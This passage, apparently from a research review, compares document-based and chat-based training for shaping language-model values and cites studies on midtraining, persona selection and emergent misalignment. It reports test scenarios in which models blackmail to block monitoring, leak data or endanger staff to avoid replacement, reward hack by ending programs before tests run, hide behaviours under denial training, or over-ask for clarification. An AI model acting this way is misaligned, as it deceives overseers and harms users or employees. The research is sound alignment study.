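The lower final rate for the advice chats doesn't show that they worked better than the documents, because the tests and models were different. The fall from 65% to 19% was on blackmail alone, in a base model with a little chat training, whereas the advice results are averages over three tests in a finished assistant. Together, the results show that neither format is necessary for broad generalisation. The documents, stories and advice chats all explained why an AI should act in a certain way, while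 the least effective honeypot transcripts mostly showed the right action.

Variety within the chat format helped too. In reinforcement learning, Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied system prompts to ordinary chat tasks without changing the users' requests. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the model improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. Part of the weakness of Claude 4's chat training may therefore have come from its examples all looking alike.

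### Compassion for animals

In Brazilek and Tidmarsh's comparison of animal-welfare documents with question-and-answer pairs, the model trained on documents scored 36 points higher on the compassion test, but it was trained on 27 times as many relevant tokens. The two datasets also contained different claims, and only the documents stated directly what an AI assistant is like. They were memos, research abstracts and news reports written from a template, which included the claim that AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest naturally develop empathy for other species. In the chats, the assistant answered questions about particular animals in 74 tokens on average.

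That difference probably mattered. In a separate experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one base model on documents that connected animal welfare with AI assistants and another on documents that promoted animal welfare without mentioning AI. The first model was noticeably more compassionate.

Many of the chat questions were also leading, such as whether yaks on organic farms were more likely to suffer brutal treatment, and a model might learn from them simply to agree. When the researchers rewrote the questions neutrally and kept the answers, the document model still led by 7 percentage points. Leading questions are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but the 7-point lead is much smaller than the original 36 points and close to the gap that remained after some later training.

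The scoring may also have favoured the documents. A language model marked each answer on points such as whether it considered animals' interests or mentioned large-scale harm to them. The documents were written to repeat phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings", so a model trained on them might score well by picking up this vocabulary without reasoning any better.

To see how long the advantage lasted, Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both models further on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

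| Further training examples | Document model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document model lost 29 points in the first stage. Both models' scores rose in the second stage, and the gap closed because the chat model improved more. General instruction training raised an untreated base model's score from about 10% to between 17% and 20%, so it can raise scores on this test without teaching compassion, probably by making a model better at answering questions.

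The documents still seem to have had some effect after the later training, but no longer a larger one than the chats. In another experiment, Brazilek and Tidmarsh compared a model trained on animal documents with one trained on documents about urban density, again after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. The animal model scored 55.7% and the control 44.8%. The animal model also showed more compassion towards humans, whom the training documents never mentioned.

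### Web pages as the assistant's replies

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined whether ordinary web pages could cause emergent misalignment. It compared datasets of equal size, whereas the animal study gave the document model more text.

The researchers began with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features that each tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature in Gemma 3 27B, for example, responded to requests for the assistant to adopt an evil persona. When they added this feature to the activations of a well-behaved model, up to 62% of its answers became misaligned. They then searched a million web pages for those that activated such features most strongly, and found many about villains, domination and abuse.

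For three of these features, they chose 1,000 pages and had a language model write a matching user question for each. In one dataset, the assistant's reply was the page itself with only the web clutter removed. In another, GPT-4o-mini used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. They also built both kinds of dataset from random pages as a control.

They counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent. This makes the results harder to interpret, because training on real web pages often made the models ramble. The last column of the table corrects for this by giving misaligned answers as a share of coherent ones. All the figures are for 1,000 examples at the highest learning rate:

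| Model | Assistant's replies in training | Misaligned | Incoherent | Misaligned among coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Selected pages | 2.3% | 73.3% | 8.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Random pages | 3.8% | 66.3% | 11.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | New answers based on selected pages | 6.3% | 16.3% | 7.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | New answers based on random pages | 3.8% | 9.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Selected pages | 4.6% | 32.1% | 6.7% |
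| Gemma 3 27B | Random pages | 1.7% | 37.1% | 2.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New answers based on selected pages | 10.4% | 9.6% | 11.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | New answers based on random pages | 4.0% | 8.8% | 4.3% |

For Gemma 3, the new answers caused more misalignment than the pages by either measure. For Gemma 2, the pages seem less harmful mainly because, after training on them, the model gave so few answers coherent enough to count. Among those answers, random pages did at least as much damage as pages about villains, which suggests that the model broke down generally rather than learning from the villains.

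Vetter and colleagues also trained models on the unedited pages, each presented as a reply to "Tell me about this". When asked a question, these models often produced something like web text. The training still strengthened the targeted feature in 21 of 23 cases, so a change in a model's internal representations need not produce the corresponding behaviour.

However, none of these datasets was in the pretraining format, since even the unedited pages were replies in a chat. The comparison varied who had written the reply, whether it read like an assistant's answer, and how much of the original content it kept. Vetter and colleagues leave open whether the question-and-answer structure or the machine-written phrasing made the difference. They suggest that the new answers may connect a persona from pretraining to the assistant's role. This would resemble what chat training did for the invented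 character Ducky.

An experiment that changed the content less shows that the style of an exchange can matter a lot even within the chat format. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote datasets that cause emergent misalignment as either requests for advice or requests for code. In one advice example, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. In the code version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Across the models and datasets they tested, the code style reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

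A likely reason is that the test questions were also conversational. Li and colleagues found that a model misbehaved more on prompts that its original version had represented as similar to the training data. Most tests of behaviour are chats, so they favour chat-trained models. Even a small lead for documents on such a test may therefore understate their effect.

### Text without the markers

To isolate the effect of the chat markers, a researcher could take transcripts in which Marlow admits doubt and make a second copy that replaces the special tokens with ordinary names. If the loss were computed on the same words of each answer in both copies, any difference between the models trained on them would come from the markers. None of the experiments described here makes this comparison.

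*The Future of Facts* (2026) comes closest to such a test, in a preliminary trial aimed at teaching facts to models that had already gone through instruction training. Training on plain sentences without a chat template made the models much worse at following instructions, so the researchers wrapped every sentence as a user's message and never used the assistant's turn. They also tried questions and answers with loss only on the answers, but this did not give strong results either.

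The trial suggests that markers can protect an assistant's existing habits while it learns new material. It doesn't show whether the assistant learns that material more deeply with or without them. Markers could well affect that too, since Maczan found that they change how often a finished model describes itself as just an AI. No one yet knows how much of the difference between document training and chat training is due to the markers.

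### Describing a behaviour and showing it

Another experiment taught the same behaviours in both formats, but with different amounts and kinds of text. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built models for testing methods of detecting hidden behaviour. They trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to play a fictional AI called PRISM-4 with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. They trained some versions on 40,000 documents reporting that evaluators had observed the behaviour, and others on 6,000 chats, half of which showed the assistant behaving that way.

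With both methods, every finished model showed its behaviour more than the original Llama did. But before measuring this, the researchers had trained all the models to deny their secrets, using data that included chats demonstrating the behaviour. The scores therefore don't show how strongly the documents alone would have affected the models' behaviour. The researchers do report that the documents were enough to produce the behaviour when a prompt told the model that it was PRISM-4.

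The models differed more clearly in what they could say about themselves. Even after the training in denial, document-trained models admitted their behaviour more readily than chat-trained ones. An automated investigator that had document-trained models continue passages of plain text, without chat markers, identified their behaviour in more than 80% of attempts. This method helped much less with chat-trained models. The document-trained models had read reports about PRISM-4 and could evidently continue them, while the chat-trained models had only practised flattery and had never seen a description of it.

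Sheshadri and colleagues' results fit with Anthropic's comparison. Documents seem to be better than chat transcripts at giving a model knowledge about a behaviour that it can recall and describe. Some of that advantage probably comes from the format, since the two versions of the constitution had nearly the same content. There is little evidence that format alone has much effect on the behaviour itself. In Anthropic's comparison, the documents were only slightly ahead on open-ended questions. They had a large lead in the animal study, but there they also contained far more text and made different claims.

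The content of the training text affected behaviour more than its format did, and the comparisons were better controlled. Rewriting the replies in the advice dataset cut misconduct from 19% to about 1% with the format unchanged. A developer who wants Marlow to admit doubt in unfamiliar situations should therefore first make sure the text explains why doubt is appropriate and makes clear that Marlow is the assistant now answering. Documents have more room for the explanation, while chats make the connection to the assistant directly. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that teaching principles and demonstrating them together worked best.

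## How documents read first change what chat training teaches

Explanations and demonstrations may work well together because a demonstration shows what an assistant does but often not why. Suppose an invented assistant, Marlow, declines to guess in every transcript. It might care about accuracy, or it might be protecting its developer from lawsuits, and every transcript fits both motives. But if Marlow later notices that it gave a user the wrong dose, concern for accuracy would lead it to report the mistake, while concern about lawsuits might lead it to keep quiet.

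Documents that the model reads before the transcripts could settle which motive it learns. Let $A$ be the accuracy motive, $L$ the lawsuit motive and $D$ the transcripts. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, gives

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(L \mid D)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid L)}$$

If the transcripts are equally likely under both motives, the last fraction is 1 and chat training leaves the odds unchanged. If documents about Marlow's concern for accuracy have set those odds at 9 to 1, they stay there after a thousand ambiguous transcripts. One transcript that is ten times as likely under the lawsuit motive would lower them to 9 to 10, and a second would lower them to 9 to 100.

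This calculation is only an analogy for training. If the analogy holds, documents will matter most when the chats are ambiguous, and a few unambiguous chats could outweigh many documents.

### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this kind of reasoning to characters. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give the response in it. Someone who slips insecure code into a program unasked is probably careless or malicious, so training on such code makes the Assistant more like that person. If the user asked for insecure code, writing it shows only that the Assistant follows instructions, which would explain why inoculation prompting works.

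On this view, documents and chats are both evidence about the same character. Marks and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin answering that way. In 2025, Hua and colleagues trained a Llama Nemotron model on documents stating that it adds type hints (notes on what kind of data a variable holds) to Python code only during evaluations. The model then added type hints when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

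Other evidence comes from traits that nobody trained for. A model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might have. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal for dangerous AIs in stories and thought experiments. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) adds evidence from inside the models, where it found directions for character traits early in pretraining that could still steer the finished assistant.

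The persona selection model is probably incomplete. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message about a coin flip that would decide its next task. Heads meant a probability problem and tails meant a plan to poison a city's water supply. Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. In tests of this kind, its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. These were the user's words, so if post-training had changed only the Assistant character, the Assistant's preferences should not have affected them. Post-trained models also contain a few internal features that their base models lack. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether all of an assistant's goals belong to the character or whether the underlying model could have some of its own. They also think much larger amounts of post-training might make their account less accurate.

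The account is also hard to refute. When an assistant makes an error that no human would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, its proponents attribute the error to the model simulating the character badly. An experiment that keeps the chats fixed and varies only the documents is a better test of whether documents read first change what chat training teaches, because the account predicts the direction of the difference in advance.

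### Two values from the same chats about cheese

For such an experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li and colleagues wrote two model specs, which are documents describing how a developer wants its model to behave. Both specs favoured the same cheeses, but one attributed this to valuing affordable, accessible things and the other to a liking for American culture. The researchers trained a separate copy of the base model Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on identical chats in which the assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie.

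The copies generalised differently. The one trained on documents about affordability chose cheaper items more often in art, transport and fashion, and the one trained on documents about American culture gave more pro-American answers to economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents and then on general instructions, without the cheese chats, showed these values less strongly.

This last comparison matters because documents praising American culture could make a model more pro-American by themselves. To show that they change what the cheese chats teach, the combination must have a larger effect than the two kinds of training have separately. If $T$ is the strength of a value in the finished model, the extra effect is

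$$I = T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{documents}} + T_{\text{neither}}$$

For example, if an untreated model scores 0.40, the chats alone give 0.45, the documents alone give 0.55 and both give 0.75, then $I$ is 0.15. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured this quantity when they repeated the cheese experiment as closely as they could on six models:

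| Model | Extra effect, affordability | Extra effect, pro-America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160 |
| Gemma | +0.115 | +0.043 |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092 |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
| Mistral Nemo | +0.199 | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084 | +0.062 |

Seven of the twelve estimates were distinguishably above zero, one of them barely, and the other five could be noise. The model with the largest effect for affordability had almost none for America, and the model with the largest effect for America had none for affordability. Chance may account for some of this unevenness, because Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, while Li and colleagues used four training runs. Still, the documents often shifted a value directly, but they influenced what the models learned from the chats less, and less reliably, than the original demonstration suggests.

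The experiment also doesn't show that the model inferred a character. Its documents explicitly linked cheese with a value, and a simple association between the two would produce the same result.

### From conversations to an email agent

Li and colleagues also applied the method to safety. In the test, the model acted as a company's email agent and learned from its messages that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that the ends justify the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

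The chats were ordinary single questions and answers in line with the spec, with no tools and no threat to the assistant. One version included written reasoning before each answer. These are the rates of harmful action:

| Model | No added training | Chats with reasoning | Documents, then chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Li and colleagues report that neither the documents nor the chats alone worked nearly as well as the two combined. This is plainly true of Qwen2.5, but less so of Qwen3. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, adding the documents to chats with reasoning lowered Qwen2.5's score from 48% to 3%, but Qwen3's only from 14% to 11%.

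Training on documents also partly substituted for including reasoning in the chats. On both models, training on documents and then on chats without reasoning worked better than training only on chats with reasoning. This could help developers who want to check a model's reasoning for signs of problems and would rather not train it to reason in an approved way.

Li and colleagues also varied the number of chats from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents fixed at 41 million tokens. Training on documents and then chats always did better than training on chats alone, and it needed 10 to 60 times fewer chats for a similar result, depending on the model and on whether the chats included reasoning. But for Qwen3, chats with reasoning did almost as well on their own at the largest numbers of chats, where both methods brought misconduct close to zero. A harder test might still show a difference,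 but on this evidence a developer with enough good reasoning data might gain little from the documents.

Like Anthropic's blackmail result, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of format, because Li and colleagues did not turn the same explanations into chats.

They did test what the documents should contain, using three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, one also explained the values behind them, and one split each rule into many narrower ones. The second and third were equally long, and all three were used to generate the same amount of training data. Both longer specs reduced misconduct. They differed more in how often the model misused its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5, this happened in 20% of cases with only the rules, 12% with the narrower rules and 2% with the explanations. Explaining a rule's purpose probably makes the rule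 harder to reinterpret in a way that defeats that purpose.

### Gemini learned to name the traits before it showed them

In June 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind described trying this method on Gemini 3 Flash, a much more capable model. They wrote a short list of good traits and generated forum threads, emails, blog posts and research papers about a world in which Gemini had those traits. For the chat stage, a larger Gemini model answered difficult requests for advice with the relevant traits in its system prompt. The researchers removed that prompt before training.

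They tested the models in situations unlike those chats. In one test, Gemini played a therapist while another model played a client who tried to make it confirm a delusion. In another, an automated auditor spent five turns trying to make the model violate a particular trait, adjusting its approach each time. Two more tests put agents under pressure to break rules or protect themselves. Chat training improved the results on all four tests. Midtraining on the documents improved most of them, and its benefit often added to that of the chats.

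The documents were much better than chats at teaching Gemini to state the traits. For example, when asked to name three important values, models trained on documents gave answers closer to the list. But the first models trained on documents did not reliably show the traits in conversation, and their knowledge scores improved before their behaviour did. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' hypothesis about what documents and chats each teach. Similarly, Minder and colleagues found that models trained on moral reflections from the start of pretraining barely differed from ordinary models on a test of values until post-training.

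Midtraining was also hard to get right. The team spent many weeks without a positive result, and its models often lost general abilities. Starting from a model that had already been chat-trained seemed to make this worse, because the documents could erode what the model had learned in chat training. The lost abilities also made test results harder to interpret, since a model that can no longer use a tool may look as if it is refusing to misuse it.

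In many of the early documents, someone criticised Gemini's behaviour, then suddenly realised that Gemini had been right. The researchers suspect this sent a muddled signal. They based later documents on a fuller description of the traits, including when not to apply them. They also used a plan for each document that specified the trait, how Gemini would show it and why the action counted as an example. They did not test these changes separately, so nobody knows which helped.

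A related problem appeared in an early chat dataset meant to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example was reasonable by itself, but none showed when not to ask. The model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?"

### Approving of reward hacking did not protect the model

A developer might use documents to make a dangerous lesson in later training harmless. Models that learn to reward hack can become broadly misaligned, perhaps because cheating on a task is evidence of bad character. Jose and Stastny tried to remove that implication before a model learns to reward hack. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix flaws in their tests. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on these documents and an equal amount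 of ordinary pretraining text.

The documents had the intended effect on two measures. The model now passed a version of the belief tests that Slocum and colleagues had used for planted facts, and it judged its own cheating more favourably than the original model did.

The next step was reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The system prompt hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Jose and Stastny then measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, eight of them from simulated conversations led by an automated auditor. The other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system from being installed, or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules.

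Models that learned to hack had misalignment scores between 0.25 and 0.36 in five runs without the documents, and between 0.37 and 0.55 in four runs with them. The document-trained models did worse on all ten components of the score. In the same reinforcement learning, an inoculation prompt that described hacking as acceptable kept misalignment close to the level of models that had never hacked.

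Some of the increase came before reinforcement learning, because training on the documents had already made the model more willing to disrupt the monitoring system. But the gap between the two groups remained when the researchers left out the test of that behavior. The document-trained models also learned to hack sooner. Jose and Stastny doubt that starting sooner gave them more practice, because once a model hacks in nearly every attempt, all its attempts earn about the same reward and further training changes it little.

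A second experiment showed that documents could steer the same kind of training. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their results. Neither these documents nor learning to hack made the model much more consequentialist alone, but the combination did, across a broad set of ethical questions. This is the pattern the cheese experiment was meant to show, and here it came from reinforcement learning on code, which included no ethical questions.

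Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can add a new association that shapes later learning, but at this scale do not easily override an old one. The original model had presumably learned a strong link between hacking and bad character from trillions of tokens of pretraining, and 200 million tokens may be too few to break it. It had no strong link between hacking and consequentialism. Jose and Stastny also describe related work by Khursheed, Sosis and Roger (2026), who tried to limit the misalignment that results from training a model to help with every request. Adding documents to chats based on a constitution brought no improvement, and the models trained on documents showed more misalignment in response to particular cues.

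A shortage of documents would explain why the approval of hacking failed to protect the model, but not why it made matters worse. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents strengthened the link between hacking and misalignment that they were supposed to weaken. Text arguing that hacking is compatible with good behaviour has to mention hacking and misalignment together, and the model may have learned that connection better than the argument.

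### Adding an association and overriding one

If documents teach new associations well, they should work especially well in an invented world. Baines and colleagues created one in which AI clerks choose crews for trading voyages. Some documents described clerks who followed a charter, a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns with no reference to cost. Others described clerks who always chose the cheapest crew. Copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, each read 190 million tokens of one kind of document. They then went through general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and minimizing cost led to the same choice.

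When the motives later conflicted, the copy trained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the copy trained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The documents had almost completely determined each copy's motive. The researchers then repeated the last stage, replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the opposite motive. This time the charter-trained copy followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit-trained copy chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

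This is roughly what the odds calculation predicts. The other 8,028 examples gave no evidence about the motive, so all the evidence in the chats pointed the other way. Being new evidently doesn't make an association durable. The charter-trained copy hadn't lost the association entirely, since it became less likely to follow the charter as the extra cost rose. In conversation it still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so questions about its values would not have revealed the change.

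In the email-agent test, it took a larger share of contradictory chats to cancel the documents' effect. When Baines and colleagues replaced 2% of Qwen2.5's chats with ones that contradicted the spec, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31%. Without the documents, the rate was 65%. At 20% contradictory chats, the document-trained Qwen2.5 did no better than a model trained on neither documents nor chats, but Qwen3 didn't reach that point until 80%. The effect may have been harder to cancel than the invented charter's because these documents supported a standard of conduct that both models presumably knew from earlier training.

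Even without contradictory examples, much of what the documents taught did not carry over. In another experiment, every chat example followed the charter, but two of its seven clauses never affected which choice was right. GLM-4.5-Air applied those two clauses 53% of the time if it had read about all seven, compared with 19% if it had not read about the charter. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone apply them. So part of the benefit seems to come from worked examples in the documents, which serve much the same purpose as chat demonstrations.

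This test was demanding because the model couldn't infer a clause about registry ranks from a general commitment to fairness. It had to remember the clause and recognise when it applied. Marlow's developer may have an easier task, since a model that learns why Marlow admits doubt could work out what to do with a contract that no document mentions.

The failure to override may not be absolute either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and taught the model its meaning with 300 million tokens of documents. The documents depicted AIs that misbehaved for research purposes in a quarantine mode marked by the token and behaved well everywhere else. The researchers then trained the model on dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, with the token in the system prompt, and tested it without the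 token. On a range of questions unlike the training data, 17% of its responses were misaligned, compared with 41% for a model given the same system prompts but not trained on the documents.

The documents limited the old association between giving harmful advice and being harmful in general by adding a new association that explained the advice. Jose and Stastny's documents also offered an explanation, but it applied everywhere. The token might have helped because it tied the explanation to the training conversations.

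But the protection was unreliable. When the system prompt mentioned "quarantine mode" in ordinary words, the misalignment rate rose from 17% to 37%. Documents in which the token made an AI relate everything to baking also reduced misalignment, to 22%, which suggests that much of the effect didn't depend on explaining bad behaviour. The method didn't work consistently on a smaller model from the same family, and inoculation prompting did at least as well in most comparisons. Training on 1.8 billion tokens of the documents gave worse results than training on 300 million. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn the bad behaviour in such documents more readily than the condition attached to it, which could also explain why the documents praising reward hacking backfired.

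These results suggest that the amount of competing evidence, from pretraining beforehand and from chats or rewards afterwards, matters more than whether an association is new. Jose and Stastny call their distinction a simplification, since documents that weaken the link between hacking and bad character also add one between hacking and helpfulness. Their two experiments also had different aims, since one used documents to produce a trait after reinforcement learning and the other used them to prevent one. A researcher could separate these explanations by using documents to link reward hacking with consequentialism, then adding documents that deny the link. The researcher would then control how strong the old association was. If the denials failed even when it was weak, the difficulty would lie in using documents to prevent a lesson.

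## Whether the effect survives ordinary post-training, and whether timing matters

In the trading experiment by Baines and colleagues, 164 contradictory examples outweighed 190 million tokens of documents. But most post-training doesn't contradict a developer's documents. It consists largely of mathematics, code, general questions and refusals of dangerous requests, and has nothing to do with why the invented assistant Marlow admits doubt. What a model learned from documents might survive such training because nothing contradicts it, or fade because nothing reinforces it. Two groups tested this with the same collection of documents and got different results.

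### Documents about well-behaved AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They trained each on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining and another 50 billion tokens in midtraining. They left this text unchanged for one model and removed most mentions of AI for another. For the other two, they added synthetic news reports, research papers, textbook chapters and film plots about an AI in a high-stakes situation, which made up about 1% of the tokens. The AI behaved as its developers would want in one model's documents and harmfully in the other's. Both sets of documents explained why the AI rejected the alternative.

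The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals that the model's developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The researchers had generated thousands of documents around each of 2,671 questions and none for the other 1,503, to check whether the lesson generalised.

Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the harmful action in 45% of the questions with matching documents, only slightly less often than if it had guessed. The rate was 31% for the model that had read little about AI, 51% for the one with documents about harmful AIs and 9% for the one with documents about well-behaved AIs. On the questions without matching documents, documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate from the ordinary model's 40% to 6%, while documents about harmful AIs made no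 difference. The documents about well-behaved AIs therefore affected the model's choices in situations that no document had described, although these questions had the same form as the others and concerned similar risks.

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 preference comparisons. The safety examples in this training mostly concerned misuse, such as toxic language and dangerous instructions, rather than deception or power-seeking. When a system prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Without that prompt, the rates were 13% and 35%. Post-training narrowed the gap between the two models but left most of it. Anthropic found something similar when it put its constitution-trained models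 through reinforcement learning.

Tice and colleagues also trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions. The rates of harmful choices stayed roughly the same. By contrast, 5,000 unrelated examples were enough to remove the advantage that Brazilek and Tidmarsh found for documents about animal welfare. The results may differ because Tice and colleagues used far more documents. The multiple-choice questions, which the models had already seen in midtraining, may also have kept them practised at the format of the test.

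The effects were weaker on behaviour less similar to the documents. Before post-training, the good examples had lowered the model's scores for manipulative and callous personality traits, but post-training removed most of these differences between models. Fiction about kind and trustworthy AIs, added in midtraining, worked much less well than documents about the kinds of dilemma in the test. The researchers think those documents may have worked mainly because they resembled the test. Stories did help in Anthropic's blackmail test, but they were added to a large set of documents about the constitution.

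### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat the experiment under conditions closer to those of a commercial product. The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same number about harmful AIs, and a third on neither. They then gave all three copies fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks. They left out safety training because it could have strengthened or hidden the documents' effect.

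On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copy with good examples chose best and the copy with bad examples chose worst, as expected. The gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models did much better overall. The gaps were smaller still on the questions without matching documents.

The researchers then used seven conversational tests. One measured compliance with OpenAI's published rules for its models, and another continued real ChatGPT conversations that tended to produce deception. On five of the seven, the copies with good examples and those with bad examples scored about the same. The good examples led to better behaviour in a blackmail scenario, but the bad ones led to better answers on a benchmark about difficult trade-offs affecting people's well-being. The three models' average scores did not differ significantly in tests where the model worked as an agent,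 such as programming problems that it could pass only by cheating.

The two studies differed in most of the ways that could matter:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters, 550 billion tokens of ordinary text | About the size of o4-mini, amount of pretraining text not given |
| Documents of each kind | 5.5 billion tokens throughout, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens after pretraining |
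| Post-training | Chat fine-tuning and preference training, with some safety examples | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, without safety examples |
| Reasoning before answering | No | Yes |
| Tests | Questions with two options | The same questions, plus conversations and agent tasks |

The results do support one explanation, that the effect depends on how closely the tests resemble the documents. OpenAI's finished models still differed on questions close to the documents, so reasoning training had not erased everything the documents taught. But they showed no consistent difference in conversations and agent tasks. Tice and colleagues' models were too small for such tasks, so their results don't show that good examples would have improved behaviour there. The two studies may therefore agree more than their headline results suggest.

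Late timing alone is a poor explanation for the smaller gaps on the original questions. Tice and colleagues trained a version that saw 500 million tokens of good examples only in midtraining, and after post-training it chose the harmful action 14% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. That amount of text is fairly close to OpenAI's, though it was probably a much larger share of the smaller model's training data. The better starting scores in OpenAI's experiment left less room for improvement, and reasoning before each answer could also have changed the result. Neither study varied these factors separately.

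Neither group varied the type of post-training either, but Baines and colleagues did in their trading world. They trained a base version of Gemma 4 on documents about the charter, the rules that some of the fictional clerks followed. They then added the resulting weight changes to the released assistant. After supervised training on examples where following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice, this model followed the charter 34 percentage points more often than a control. After reinforcement learning on the same task without written reasoning, its lead was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew.

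When the model could reason in writing, it had a moderate lead before reinforcement learning and lost a little of it afterwards. It often reasoned about ideas from the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then picked the cheapest crew anyway. Reinforcement learning had not removed what the model learned from the documents, but the model often failed to act on it. OpenAI's type of post-training is therefore a plausible part of the explanation, though one invented task is weak evidence about a commercial pipeline.

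Another experiment by Baines and colleagues suggests that training can weaken a lesson without contradicting it. They trained models on documents about "Python 4", a fictional version of the programming language in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of eight new rules. The models got better at those four but used the other four, which only the documents had taught, less often. A long run of programs without a rule may look like evidence that the rule doesn't apply. In the same way, a thousand transcripts in which Marlow happens to know the answer might weaken its habit of admitting doubt.

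### When bad examples seemed to help

Both groups found cases in which documents about harmful AIs left the later model better behaved than no documents did. In OpenAI's conversational tests, models trained on either kind of document scored at least as well as the baseline. If the models had just copied the AIs they read about, the two kinds should have had opposite effects. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made AI safety more prominent to the model, however the AIs in them behaved. They may also have made the model better at noticing that it was being tested, which would raise its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

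In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the effect depended on when the model read the documents. They compared documents spread throughout training with documents added only in midtraining or in a short extra stage after it. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action on the questions with matching documents. In the last column, a system prompt described the model as helpful, honest and harmless:

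| Documents added | Before post-training | After, no system prompt | After, with system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 35% | 34% |
| Well-behaved AIs, throughout | 9% | 13% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AIs, midtraining only | 6% | 24% | 14% |
| Well-behaved AIs, after midtraining | 1% | 15% | 9% |
| Harmful AIs, throughout | 51% | 27% | 21% |
| Harmful AIs, midtraining only | 67% | 45% | 42% |
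| Harmful AIs, after midtraining | 74% | 46% | 43% |

When documents about harmful AIs were included throughout training, the finished model made harmful choices 21% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Including them late made the model do worse. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure gives a model a clearer internal representation of bad behaviour, which post-training can then suppress more easily. This would fit Maini and colleagues' finding that models trained only on the safest text complied with more harmful requests. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the rate of harmful choices in the model trained on these documents throughout dropped sharply at the start of midtraining, before any post-training and while the training data still included such documents. The researchers could not explain this drop.

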